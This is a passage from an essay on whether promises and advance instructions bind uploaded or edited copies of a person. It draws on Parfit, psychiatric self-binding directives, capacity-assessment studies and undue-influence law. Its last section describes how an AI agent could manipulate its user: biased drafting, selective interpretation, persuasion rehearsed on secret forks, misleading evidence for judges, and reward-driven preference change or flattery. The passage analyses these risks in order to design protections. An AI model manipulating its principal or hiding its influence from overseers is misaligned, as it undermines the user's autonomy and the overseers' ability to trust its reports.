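
### The Russian nobleman

Parfit also describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries to guard against his own change of mind. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses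 them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self".

In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks that the man's wife might reasonably feel she has obligations to two different people, and that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

The Russian's case differs from ordinary cases of protecting someone from himself, as when a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Parfit points out that the friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. The Russian is of sound mind, and most of us think that such a person can always release someone from a promise made to him. His wife can therefore consider herself still bound only if she thinks that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. If the young man is gone, nobody can release her, just as nobody can release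 us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

An AI agent could treat Ada at 60 in the same way and regard C as her corrupted later self. But the Russian feared losing particular ideals by any means, and he presumably lost them by growing older. Ada's rule covers only edits, so it would not stop a copy that had slowly become callous. To get the protection he wanted, she would have to say which of her values she considers essential.

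Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his own view inconsistently. If the middle-aged man is a different self and so cannot release his wife from her promise, he also cannot be bound by what the young man signed, so the young man had no right to give away a later self's inheritance.

Beck also asks whether the wife is still the same self. Some twenty years have passed, and Parfit himself says he remembers few of his experiences from twenty years before. If the husband has become a new self, the wife may have too, and then she never made the promise. She may not even be his wife, since she made her vows to a man who, on this view, is as good as dead. Even if the change is only a matter of degree, the husband keeps many of his memories and character traits, so he should keep some power to release her.

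The points about the marriage seem to be me-too arguments that Parfit could partly answer by saying that we need not treat every change as a new self.

Unlike his wife, he has lost his ideals. Beck's complaint about the inheritance is harder to answer. It is weaker against Ada, who already owned her house when she signed, but it applies fully to anything B earns for itself.

Paul Schofield sides more directly with the later self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we owe it to ourselves not to hamstring our future choices, and uses the Russian as an example. The young man cannot waive this duty because he does not yet have the point of view of the man who will live with the result. On this view, B may have a grievance against Ada for restricting its choices.

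### Committing somebody who is almost you

The dilemma assumes that B is either Ada or somebody else, and Parfit thought this was the wrong question. He says that when a person divides, the two resulting people are distinct from each other, but each is as close to the original as she is to herself tomorrow. Commitments could then weaken gradually as memory, character and intentions change. B would be almost fully committed on its first day and less so after ten years as software.

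This gives B some reason to respect the sentence even if B is not Ada, but it doesn't stop B from cancelling. If B is as close to the signer as the signer would have been to herself the next day, B seems to have as good a claim to the signer's power to change her mind as to her obligations.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, asked whether a later self "starts with a clean slate". He noted that I can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, because I can promise to help anyone, but if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, you may doubt that I can speak for them. He compared later selves with children, who perhaps inherit some of their parents' commitments, although most of us think they do not.

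In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Parfit that, whatever the metaphysics, a person has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as the future occupant of her body. This may explain why Ada at 60 should have planned for Ada at 80. The implications for B, which has never occupied her body, are less clear.

### Three ways out

Ada could avoid relying on an instruction by putting the house into an irrevocable trust before the scan. The transfer works whether or not B is Ada, because Ada kept no power over the sale and a B who is somebody else never had any.

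A serious drawback of this solution is that Ada can't undo the trust either. If she wants to move nearer her nephew at 62, she will need the trustee or a court to help her. The trust is also limited in what it can hold. She can put her house in it, but not her future medical decisions or the orders she will want to give her AI agent next year.

She could instead require two people to agree before anyone cancels the sentence, as the Russian did with his wife. If B is somebody else, this works, since B has only the half-share in the decision that Ada gave it. If B is Ada, B can try to cancel the requirement itself, much as the general cancelled his order to ignore later orders. The requirement holds only if someone outside enforces it, for example a trustee whose deed demands both signatures. Ada would also have to decide who gets a vote. If every copy has one, C can block any change meant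 to keep it out. (How several accepted copies should share authority is a further question.)

A promise between Ada and a third party might also help, depending on who makes it. If the nephew promises Ada that he will never help a copy to sell, Ada can release him, and so can B if B is Ada. If Ada promises the nephew that she will keep the house, only he can release her. B is then bound if B is Ada. If B is not Ada, B made no promise, but it also doesn't own the house and can sell only if Ada authorizes it, which she can refuse to do.

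This is probably the neatest answer to the dilemma, but it depends heavily on the nephew. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing in return, so Ada would need a contract or deed. The nephew might also release B for a share of the price.

### Telling others whom to obey

Most of what Ada wants does not require B to obey her. She wants the bank, the trustee and the AI agent to refuse certain instructions. She could rewrite the sentence accordingly:

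> My AI agent and my trustee must not act on any copy's instruction to sell my house while I am living in it.

B has no duty under this version, so it doesn't need to be released from one. It may think the rule foolish, say so, and argue for a care home, but nobody will carry out the sale. If B is a different person from Ada, she has treated it the same as any other stranger who lacks authority over her house.

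The agreement to delete Dennett's chatbot, which Karpus and Strasser describe, likewise bound his colleagues and not the chatbot.

If B is Ada, however, the AI agent is refusing its own principal, and Parfit's example of the general seems to show that it should not. But the general's troops knew who he was. Suppose that three men in the same uniform arrive at the camp, each claiming to be the general, and one orders a retreat while another orders an attack. An earlier order to follow only the man carrying a certain seal would be very useful, because the troops could use it to recognise the general, who would still be free to change his mind.

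Ada's rule about edited copies can work like a general's seal. The AI agent can refuse C for lacking the credential Ada specified, without deciding whether C is Ada. The drawback is that the rule may shut out the real Ada, just as a general may lose his seal. A bank may likewise turn away an account's owner because she doesn't have her card, but we accept this because she can return with her passport. A shut-out copy needs a similar remedy, such as a hearing before the judge Ada named. If a court then finds that the copy is Ada, the AI agent should let it change the rule.

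The rule against selling the house, by contrast, applies even to a copy that everybody accepts as Ada. It therefore cannot be defended as a way of recognising her, and B could fairly compare it with the general's order to disregard later orders. To make that rule binding, Ada needs the trust or the promise to her nephew.

Because the declaration directs other people, B also remains free to earn money, hire its own AI agent and decline to help Ada at all. B owes her something only if it agrees to after it starts running. She could make its authority conditional on accepting an agent's duties, and its own promise would then bind B, whether or not it is the same person as Ada.

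### Whether both forks inherit a promise

Suppose Ada borrowed $10,000 from her brother before the scan and promised to visit him every month. B and C both remember promising.

In a passage quoted in *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit imagines a dying man talking by video to his Replica on Mars. The Replica assures him that it will care for his wife and children and finish his book, since it has all of his intentions. But intending to do something is different from owing it to someone. The Replica could lose interest in the book without wronging anybody, whereas the brother would have a complaint if nobody repaid him.

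While Ada is alive, she still owes the money, so there is little reason to hold a copy liable. The harder case is an upload whose original did not survive the scan. If neither fork inherited the debt, anyone could escape a loan by being copied. If each fork inherited all of it separately, the brother would collect $20,000. It seems fairest that he neither gain nor lose because his sister was copied, so he could claim from either fork until he had his $10,000, and the forks could divide the cost.

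The monthly visit is harder to share. The brother may want to see B and dread seeing C, or find both visits upsetting. Since he can release a promisor, he could excuse one fork and hold the other to the promise.

Parfit's remarks allow for such an arrangement. He called the principle of commitment conventional or "artificial", and thought this might protect it from a change of view about what persons are. He also warned that a man who robbed a bank this morning cannot escape responsibility by blaming a past self. C's new taste for risk is also a poor excuse, because it has little to do with whether a loan should be repaid.

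The declaration, however, was an instruction, so C inherits no promise from it unless Ada also promised somebody that edited copies would stay away from her affairs. But C has no claim to the house if it denies having signed. If it says that it did sign, it must explain why it may cancel the part it dislikes while B and Ada may not restore that part.

### Whom people feel they owe

Nobody has tested what people think about promises made by someone who was later copied. Two sets of experiments come fairly close.

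In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked Americans to think of someone close to them, then imagine that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Some participants read that neither patient's mind had changed, others that both patients had lost all their memories, and others that both had lost their moral conscience. In the first study (290 participants), there was only enough medicine to save one patient. In the second (288 participants), participants could take one patient home and become their full-time carer.

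| What both patients lost | Saved the patient with the loved one's brain | Saved neither | Cared for the patient with the loved one's brain | Cared for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 7% | 76% | 16% |
| Memories | 86% | 5% | 61% | 28% |
| Moral conscience | 67% | 23% | 63% | 32% |

At most 12% of any group chose the loved one's old body, so people mostly felt a duty to the patient with the loved one's brain. It is much less clear whether that duty depended on memory or moral character. In the first study, a loss of conscience made people more willing to save neither patient, while a loss of memories did not. But when Everett and colleagues asked directly whom participants had a duty to protect, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the second study, the felt duty to provide care fell by about the same amount after either loss.

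Some participants may also have been unwilling to rescue a patient without a conscience because such a person might be dangerous, rather than because they thought their loved one was gone. Every version of the story involved moving a living brain. B has no brain, so we cannot infer from the results whether people would feel the same duties towards software.

The other experiments are closer to Ada's situation because they involve two claimants and some property. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked participants to imagine that an accident had split them into two people. Each feature of the original (body, psychology, memory, friends and possessions) went to one of the two. In the first study, 704 participants divided $100,000 of insurance money. The most common answer was an equal split, but on average more went to whoever had the memories or the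 psychology. In the second, 821 participants had to give an indivisible inheritance to one of the two. Having the original's memories multiplied a claimant's odds of being chosen by about 9.5, and having the psychology by 3.7. The body and friends mattered a little, and possessions made no significant difference.

Participants also rated moral values as less important to identity than memories or personality, which fits poorly with the idea that moral character matters most. Some identified with both claimants at once, which philosophers regard as a contradiction.

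If bank staff and judges think as these participants did, many will find C, which has the same memories of Ada's life, nearly as convincing as B, and some will want to split the house between them. Ada's rule is stricter than most people's instincts, so she should explain it in the declaration.

Neither team asked what the changed person owes, but Everett and colleagues suggest a way to find out. Researchers could tell people that the stranger had committed a crime before the transplant, then ask whether they would hold the patient with his brain less responsible if that patient had since lost the stranger's memories or conscience. A similar study could replace the crime with a signed promise and the transplant with copying.

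### Whether Ada wrongs C

C remembers paying for the house and planting things in the garden. It thinks of the place as home but now has no say over it, because of an edit it did not ask for.

If C is Ada, her trustee is seriously wronging her by keeping her out of her own property. If C is somebody else, it is hard to see what C was owed. Ada could have left the house to a charity, and C's memories of buying it would not make that unjust.

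On Parfit's view C is neither, but one of Ada's future selves, and Schofield's argument then suggests that Ada owed C some consideration. Critics of Schofield answer that people may impose burdens on their future selves for their own greater good, as when someone takes a medicine that cures her today but has unpleasant side effects later. That answer does not help Ada much, because the patient who suffers the side effects is also the one who was cured, whereas C bears the burden of a rule that benefits Ada and B. Parfit notes that most of us see no unfairness in imposing a hardship on a child for the child's own later good, but object if only a younger brother will benefit, and C's situation is closer to the second case.

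Still, Ada can refuse C authority over the house without refusing it everything. She might owe it a chance to show that nobody edited it, and perhaps enough money to keep running while it finds work. A generous allowance would be risky, because people could make edited copies to collect it. Whoever paid for the edit wronged C more than Ada did, and the trustee could try to recover the money from them.

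## Limiting revocation, and what psychiatric self-binding directives show

A trust can stop a copy from getting the house, but Ada's AI agent still follows the declaration, and someone who wants C in charge could try to get the declaration cancelled. They might persuade Ada to drop the rule against edited copies while she is still competent, perhaps when she is tired in the weeks after a hospital stay, and she may regret it by the summer. Could she say in advance that a revocation made in such a state doesn't count?

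Some people with bipolar disorder similarly want to limit their own power to refuse treatment later. A self-binding directive is an advance directive in which the author instructs others to overrule the author's later refusal. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them to his death.

### P and his warning signs

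*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. His manic episodes last a few months, and during them he feels well and resists treatment. In one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. Doctors can treat him by force, but they usually wait until he has become much worse. When he is well, P says this is too late and that he wants them to act at the first signs, which for him include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

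England has no established procedure for this, so Gergel and Owen propose one. While P is well, somebody checks that he has capacity and that nobody is putting pressure on him. He then writes the directive with a clinician who knows his history. He lists his warning signs and may say how many must appear. When they do, his clinicians offer him the agreed treatment. If he refuses, they immediately assess whether he still has the capacity to decide about treatment, using the directive as evidence of how his illness begins. If he has lost that capacity, they may detain and treat him, under the supervision of the usual tribunal or court.

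The warning signs therefore lead only to an assessment, and P may still refuse treatment if he passes it. He may revoke the directive only while he has capacity. His refusal in a crisis does not revoke it, because by then the assessors have found that he lacks the capacity to do so.

Other versions leave out the second assessment. Gergel and Owen criticise a Dutch example in which a woman could be detained and treated for six weeks if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, which many healthy people also do. But some writers think a self-binding directive must bind its author even when she is competent, since otherwise it adds little to an ordinary advance directive.

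The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current requirements. The person making the directive must be at least 16 and write it in consultation with the professional treating them, and an independent doctor must confirm that they have capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it. Clinicians also need legal authorisation before they use force.

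In the United States, the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023), a model law for the states, lets people make part of a mental health directive irrevocable during a psychiatric event that they describe in it. The irrevocable provision must be in a separate document, and two witnesses must attest that the person understood it and chose it freely. As the act is worded, the person's power to revoke depends on whether the event is happening, so a state that adopted the act could hold someone to a directive without first finding that they had lost capacity. The act allows this only for mental health care, so Ada could not use it to make her instructions about the house or her AI agent irrevocable.

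Overruling P is also easier to justify than overruling Ada. He has been manic many times, so he knows what he is like in both states. People usually regain capacity after mania, often within about a month, and he can then say whether he is glad that his doctors overruled him. Ada signs before she has ever had dementia, and she will not recover from it to say whether she is glad. B and C are not having episodes.

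### What patients and clinicians say

The largest study of patients' views is a British internet survey from 2017, which Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

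The researchers also had 565 usable written explanations, 82% of them from supporters. Nearly nine in ten of those supporters said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One respondent who already used a directive to let staff detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Only 65 of the people who gave reasons opposed the idea. About half of them had practical worries, for example that a plan would go out of date. Two in five said their thinking could still be valid when they were ill, and as many objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another was happy and productive when manic and did not want a psychiatrist to stop the mania.

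These results probably overstate the support for compulsory treatment. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and they may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. Respondents were told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked about respecting a care plan that the patient no longer agreed with, with no mention of force or detention. Most of those who explained their answers seemed to assume that others would overrule them only once their judgment was impaired, so their support is weak evidence of support for a clause that binds a competent person.

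For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands who had experience with legally enforceable directives: seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and one policy expert. The interviewees valued earlier treatment and having more say in it. Some patients accepted care voluntarily when somebody reminded them of what they had written, so force was unnecessary.

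Their complaints were mostly about getting the directives to work. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, but the authorisation, due within three days, did not arrive in time. According to Scholten and colleagues, the procedure can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in a few days. One hospital ward learned about a patient's directive only a week after admitting her. In another case, a patient's sister correctly warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill, but staff who had seen the patient the day before thought she was fine.

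Van Melle and colleagues warn that their participants were likely to favour directives, because the study included patients who had one and professionals who had helped patients write one. Few people in the Netherlands have a directive. They suggest letting a trusted person and the patient's psychiatrist apply together to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

German law does not let people authorise compulsory treatment on their own terms in this way, so Potthoff, Finke and colleagues asked about a hypothetical arrangement in their German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022). They interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and held a focus group with five researchers. Most participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks if there were proper safeguards. One patient's co-workers had tried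 and failed to have a guardian appointed during a manic episode, and the patient often wished afterwards that they had succeeded. Participants were warier of early forced medication than of early admission to hospital.

The participants also worried about mistakes in assessing capacity. An assessor could wrongly decide that someone has lost capacity when the directive is about to take effect, or has regained it when they want to revoke the directive. The participants suggested using more than one psychiatrist, including one who is not treating the patient.

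### How often assessors disagree

Two psychiatrists are a safeguard only if they can judge capacity reliably. Hart doubts that they can, and cites three studies. In one, five clinicians assessing people with Alzheimer's agreed in only 56% of cases. In another, 99 psychiatrists considered the same patient, and 40% of them found the patient capable of consenting. In a third, five psychiatrists varied widely in their judgments of 555 interviews with 188 patients.

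The details make these figures less alarming. The 56% comes from *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), in which five doctors watched videotaped interviews with 29 patients and 16 healthy older people. The doctors agreed on 98% of judgments about the healthy group, but the patients had mild Alzheimer's, the stage at which capacity is hardest to judge. The 40–60 split concerned a single patient, so it doesn't show how often psychiatrists disagree in general. The 555 interviews were about appointing someone to make research decisions and joining hypothetical drug and brain surgery trials, and few psychiatrists have much practice assessing capacity for such decisions.

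Other studies found better agreement. For *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (2005), Cairns, Maddock and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients in a London hospital, up to a week apart. Both interviewers used a standard set of questions about whether the patient understood the treatment, saw how it applied to them, could compare it with having no treatment, and could state a choice. Four senior clinicians then judged the same patients from transcripts. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

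| Who judged | What they judged from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five doctors, patients with mild Alzheimer's | Videotaped interviews | 0.14 |
| Two interviewers, psychiatric inpatients | Separate interviews | 0.82 |
| Senior clinicians compared with an interviewer | Transcripts only | 0.60 |
| Senior clinicians compared with an interviewer | Transcripts and a short case history | 0.84 |
| Interviewers compared with ward staff | Interviews, and the staff's knowledge of the patient | 0.51 |

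How well assessors agree about a patient's competency seems to depend a good deal on their method. Kitamura and Kitamura (2000), in *Reliability of clinical judgment of patients' competency to give informed consent*, asked 176 members of a Japanese psychiatric society to judge five written cases and found only slight agreement. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health*, five experts from different specialties also varied significantly when they relied on clinical judgment alone. By contrast, *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a review of 37 papers, reports high agreement between assessors using formal tests.

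Assessors can agree closely and still be wrong. Cairns and colleagues thought they had probably been readier to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. Similarly, if Ada's assessors thought it foolish to let C manage her savings, they might mistake her wish to do so for a sign of confusion.

The London study also left out some of the hardest cases. Of the 127 patients the researchers approached, only 55 completed both interviews, and staff judged some of the others too disturbed to take part. When the clinicians did disagree, it was often about how consistent a patient had to be. Some accepted a few moments of insight as enough, while others thought any significant wavering showed a lack of capacity. Ada can settle that in her declaration, for instance by requiring that she give the same answer on two different days.

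### A revocation clause for Ada

She might write:

> I may revoke this declaration while I have capacity. My revocation takes effect if I repeat it to my judge after thirty days. In the meantime, nobody may sell my house, move me out of it or give a new copy authority, unless my judge agrees that I am in danger. If my judge doubts my capacity, two assessors with no interest in my property must interview me separately and in private. If they disagree, a third decides. A copy may revoke this declaration only if two of the following three people agree: my nephew, my lawyer and my judge. The declaration expires after five years unless I renew it. If I lose capacity, it continues until ten years after my death, and my judge must review it every year.

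The waiting period is Ada's closest equivalent to P's recovery. If she revoked because she was exhausted or frightened, she may feel differently a month later. The wait won't help if the cause lasts. An edited copy will still be edited at the end of the month, and somebody who has spent weeks persuading her can continue for another thirty days. An AI agent that talks to her every morning could easily do this.

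Waiting is also risky when the revocation is genuine. In the Netherlands, a patient's illness can get much worse before a court authorises treatment. Ada's clause therefore blocks irreversible steps by both sides. If the declaration told her trustee to sell the house and she revoked it, he could not complete the sale before the thirty days were up.

The independent assessors correspond to the doctors who examine P. They should have a standard set of questions and a short account of Ada's history, as the London interviewers did. The account should not come only from her AI agent or the company that runs B, because whoever writes it can influence the result. The assessors also need to ask what she thinks will happen to her. People in mania often reason fluently but cannot see that they are ill or that a risk applies to them, and a memory test would miss this.

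Assessors are much less useful for copies. Nobody has tested a capacity interview on an upload, and C would probably do well in one, because the edit changed its appetite for risk and left its reasoning alone. That is why the clause asks people outside to approve a copy's revocation, instead of asking whether the copy is competent. (If B is Ada, B can still claim the right to cancel this requirement too, which is the dilemma that a trust or a promise to the nephew might avoid.)

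Requiring more people to agree to a revocation makes them less likely to approve a bad one but more likely to block a good one. Suppose the nephew, the lawyer and the judge are each wrong about a revocation one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If all three had to agree, they would approve 0.1% of bad revocations but block 27% of good ones. If two were enough, both rates would be about 3%. In practice their mistakes will not be independent, because all three may hear the same story from the same AI agent.

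An expiry date deals with the complaint that plans go out of date. Dutch patients could improve their directives after another episode, and one said she learned more each time she fell ill. Ada will have no such episodes to learn from, but by her second renewal she may have lived with B for several years and know whether she trusts it. Each renewal also makes it harder to argue that she signed on a whim. The five-year limit has to stop applying when she loses capacity, or her declaration could lapse just when she needs it. For the same reason, her judge should review whether B still meets her description but should not be able to rewrite it.

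The declaration also needs to be where people can find it. Her AI agent can check it quickly, but a hospital or bank might act before anyone mentions it, as the Dutch ward did.

### When nobody is sure

Suppose Ada revokes the rule against edited copies, and her judge cannot tell whether somebody induced her to do it. Let q be the chance that somebody did. Let L be the loss from honouring an induced revocation, and M the loss from refusing a genuine one. Honouring the revocation has an expected loss of qL, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − q)M. Honouring it is better when

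(1 − q)M > qL, or equivalently q < M / (L + M).

If L is ten times M, the judge should honour the revocation only when q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose C would lose $500,000 of Ada's money if somebody had tricked her into giving it authority, and refusing a genuine revocation would cost her $50,000. At a 5% chance of trickery, the expected loss is $25,000 from honouring the revocation and $47,500 from refusing it, so the judge should honour it. At a 20% chance, the expected losses are $100,000 and $40,000, so the judge should refuse it.

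Investigating first may be better than honouring the revocation at once or refusing it outright. Suppose an investigation costs $5,000, including the cost of the delay, and catches four out of five induced revocations without ever rejecting a genuine one. At a 5% chance of trickery, the total expected cost is $10,000, half of it from the induced revocations that the investigation misses. On these figures, investigating is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of trickery is between 1.25% and 30%. Below that range it is cheaper to honour the revocation at once, and above it to refuse. A real investigation would also sometimes reject genuine revocations, which would narrow the range.

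Estimating q is hard. Doctors treating mania can start from a study, cited by Gergel and Owen, that found impaired capacity in 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania. No similar figure exists for revoked declarations. The review of 37 papers found that a median of 29% of psychiatric patients lacked capacity, so even being in a psychiatric hospital does not show that a person lacks capacity.

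The value of q also depends on the rule. If Ada's judge honours every revocation at once, more people will find it worthwhile to induce one. If the judge refuses whenever there is a 9% chance of trickery, a relative who dislikes Ada's decision can block it just by making trickery seem fairly likely. The judge should therefore want evidence that a particular person did something, such as hiding letters from Ada or threatening to stop visiting.

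The formula also gives losses the same weight no matter who suffers them. If Ada loses her savings and B loses the money for its servers, the judge can't use the total to decide whose loss should count for more.

More importantly, the formula leaves out the wrong of overruling a competent person. Suppose Ada has thought about C for a year, passes every assessment, and wants to drop the rule because she has come to like C. If there is a 20% chance that C's backers gave her the idea, a judge following the formula must refuse. Under Gergel and Owen's principle, anyone with capacity must be free to revoke, even if doing so is a serious mistake. People are allowed to lend money to unreliable friends, even though the friend often suggests the loan.

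Adding this wrong to M would require a dollar value for it, and nobody can say what that value should be. At $500,000, for example, the judge should honour Ada's revocation unless the chance of trickery was above about 52%. With any fixed value, a large enough L would still let the judge overrule her. It seems better to use the formula only to decide how long to wait and how carefully to investigate. If Ada still has capacity at the end of the thirty days and repeats her revocation, the judge should accept it unless someone has shown that she was deceived or threatened.

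Refusing B's revocation overrules a competent woman about her own affairs only if B is Ada, so the judge may not even know whether there is that wrong to consider.

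## How an AI could manipulate the declaration, and what protects it

Ada's AI agent drafts her letters, keeps her records and advises her on the declaration, which decides whose orders the agent must follow. If a judge suspects that somebody induced her to revoke the declaration, the agent could be responsible, though the judge will probably look first at her relatives and C's backers.

This can go wrong even if nobody designs the AI agent to be malicious. The company that supplies it may earn more when Ada keeps several copies running. Or its training may have rewarded it for satisfying users, and C may be easier to satisfy than Ada. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one possible result "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over a long period, so that the system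 then seems to be serving the user's wishes.

### From the first draft to the last certificate

Before Ada signs, the main danger is that she might not realise she has certain choices. An AI agent that drafts the declaration could leave out the option of a human judge, or include a standard line saying that small adjustments are not edits. If this misleads her before the scan, B starts life with the same mistaken beliefs, so B's later confirmation that the document is what Ada wanted would be weak evidence, even if sincere.

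Once the declaration is in force, the AI agent has to interpret words such as "faithful" and "edited", and nobody reviews most of its interpretations. It could treat C's edit as routine maintenance, or send doubtful cases to the judge only when they concern B. Each decision might be defensible, and the bias would show only across many of them. To detect it, the judge would need to inspect a random sample of the cases the AI agent did not send.

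Any rule that recognises whoever fits a description also lets people create someone who fits it. Without editing any copy, the AI agent could start ten uploads from Ada's scan, expose each to different books and people for a year, and present the one whose wishes were easiest to carry out. That copy would satisfy Ada's clause against edits because it had changed only through learning.

B is vulnerable to persuasion in a way that Ada is not, because an attacker can practise on forks of B. Bonagiri and colleagues describe an invented patient, Diego, whose clinic tests treatments on a computer model of his mind before trying them on him. A secret fork of B would be a far better model. If each argument independently has a 5% chance of persuading B to revoke, an attacker who tries 60 arguments on 60 forks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. B then hears only that argument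 and has no way of knowing about the other forks.

Finally, the judge or trust protector depends on evidence that others supply. Ada's AI agent could send a misleading selection of her records, or so many that nobody reads them all. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story about a householder whose AI agents may have broken into government systems. He asks one of the AI systems involved to investigate, but others no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan. A judge who relied on Ada's AI agent to explain what had happened would also be making the mistake of asking a system involved in the events to investigate them.

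### What courts count as undue influence

A court can set aside a will or power of attorney if pressure, or the abuse of a trusting relationship, replaced the signer's own decision. The document is then invalid because it did not come from the signer's free will (Gutierrez, 2026, *Moving beyond the hallmarks of undue influence*). Horton and Weisbord (2024), in *The New Undue Influence*, call the doctrine of undue influence "a hazy combination of fraud and duress". It is hard to apply, partly because relatives usually sue after the signer, the one person who could describe the pressure, has died.

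Courts therefore rely heavily on circumstances. In many American states, the challenger first shows that the signer trusted or depended on the person accused, who might be a carer or a child who ran the signer's affairs. The challenger then points to suspicious circumstances, such as the signer being ill or isolated, or the accused helping to prepare a document that suddenly reversed an earlier plan. Together these can create a presumption of undue influence. The other side then has the burden of showing that the signer acted freely, perhaps by proving that she had independent advice. States differ on how much the other side must prove.

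English courts use a similar presumption for gifts made during life, when the giver trusted the recipient and the gift calls for an explanation. They do not use it for wills, so anyone challenging a will has to prove coercion. Summerton (2025), in *Undue Influence and Wills*, calls that test nearly impossible to meet in practice, and the Law Commission has proposed reform. If Ada's declaration were a lasting power of attorney, the Court of Protection could block it if someone proved fraud or undue pressure.

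Suppose that, a week after leaving hospital, Ada signs an amendment admitting C. Her AI agent suggested it, wrote it and arranged a video call with the witnesses. If a nephew who stood to gain had done this, many American courts would presume undue influence. Hull & Hull's *Undue Influence in the Digital Age* (2025) recommends a closer look when a sudden change to an electronic will benefits whoever is helping with the technology. It also warns that witnesses on a video call cannot tell who else is in the room. They could just as easily miss an AI agent prompting Ada through an earpiece.

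A vague doctrine might be especially risky for B. According to Horton and Weisbord, scholars have long complained that judges and juries used it to favor a dead person's family over people in less traditional relationships with that person. Horton and Weisbord's own study of recent cases found no meaningful link between the outcomes and the parties' relationship to the person who signed. But those cases involved human beneficiaries, and a jury might find a software copy harder to accept than an unmarried partner.

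### When the adviser is software

Unlike the nephew, the AI agent cannot inherit anything, give back a gift or be liable for damages. *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) points out that courts generally apply the doctrine of undue influence between humans, whereas AI assistants are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define.

A court might avoid this difficulty by asking whether Ada acted freely. Courts have set aside gifts because someone other than the recipient pressured the giver into making them, even when the recipient knew nothing about it. On that approach, it would not matter whether the AI agent meant to exploit her. But if the burden of proof shifts, the court would still have to decide who bears it.

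In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that a company that offers users an AI adviser can become their fiduciary, meaning that the law requires it to act loyally for them. The company can take on fiduciary duties through how it markets and designs the adviser, and even through what the AI system says to gain users' trust. It could not escape those duties through standard terms of service. The duty of loyalty would forbid it to serve its own interests at the user's expense or exploit the user's emotional reliance.

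An AI agent that urged Ada to admit C would look disloyal if the company that supplied it also sold server time to her copies. The company would also be well placed to answer the accusation, since it would hold the logs. Marks thinks courts could adopt this approach without new legislation, but it remains a proposal. An award of damages against the company also would not determine which copy a bank should obey.

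Slow influence is harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes a hypothetical AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until its user's political views become more intolerant, and finds significant gaps in the law. Ada's AI agent might similarly spend two years making her fond of C. A court would have no hurried signature or sudden change of plan to find suspicious.

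### Giving an AI agent a reason to change minds

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine how the goal that designers set for an AI system can reward it for changing its user's preferences. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system chooses actions step by step and earns a reward at each step. Their version, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

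- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, as judged by the person in cognitive state θ.

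An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the person may judge the same step differently before and after the change. Somebody has to choose whose judgment counts. If the AI system acts for H steps, numbered from 0, three of the possible rules are:

- Initial self: add up R_θ₀, so that the person at the start judges every step.
- Current self: add up R_θₜ, so that the person judges each step as it happens.
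- Final self: add up R_θ_H, so that the person at the end judges every step in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues compare the current-self rule with recommendation systems that learn from clicks, because users click on what they want at that moment. The final-self rule resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can get a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

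### Ada's two plans

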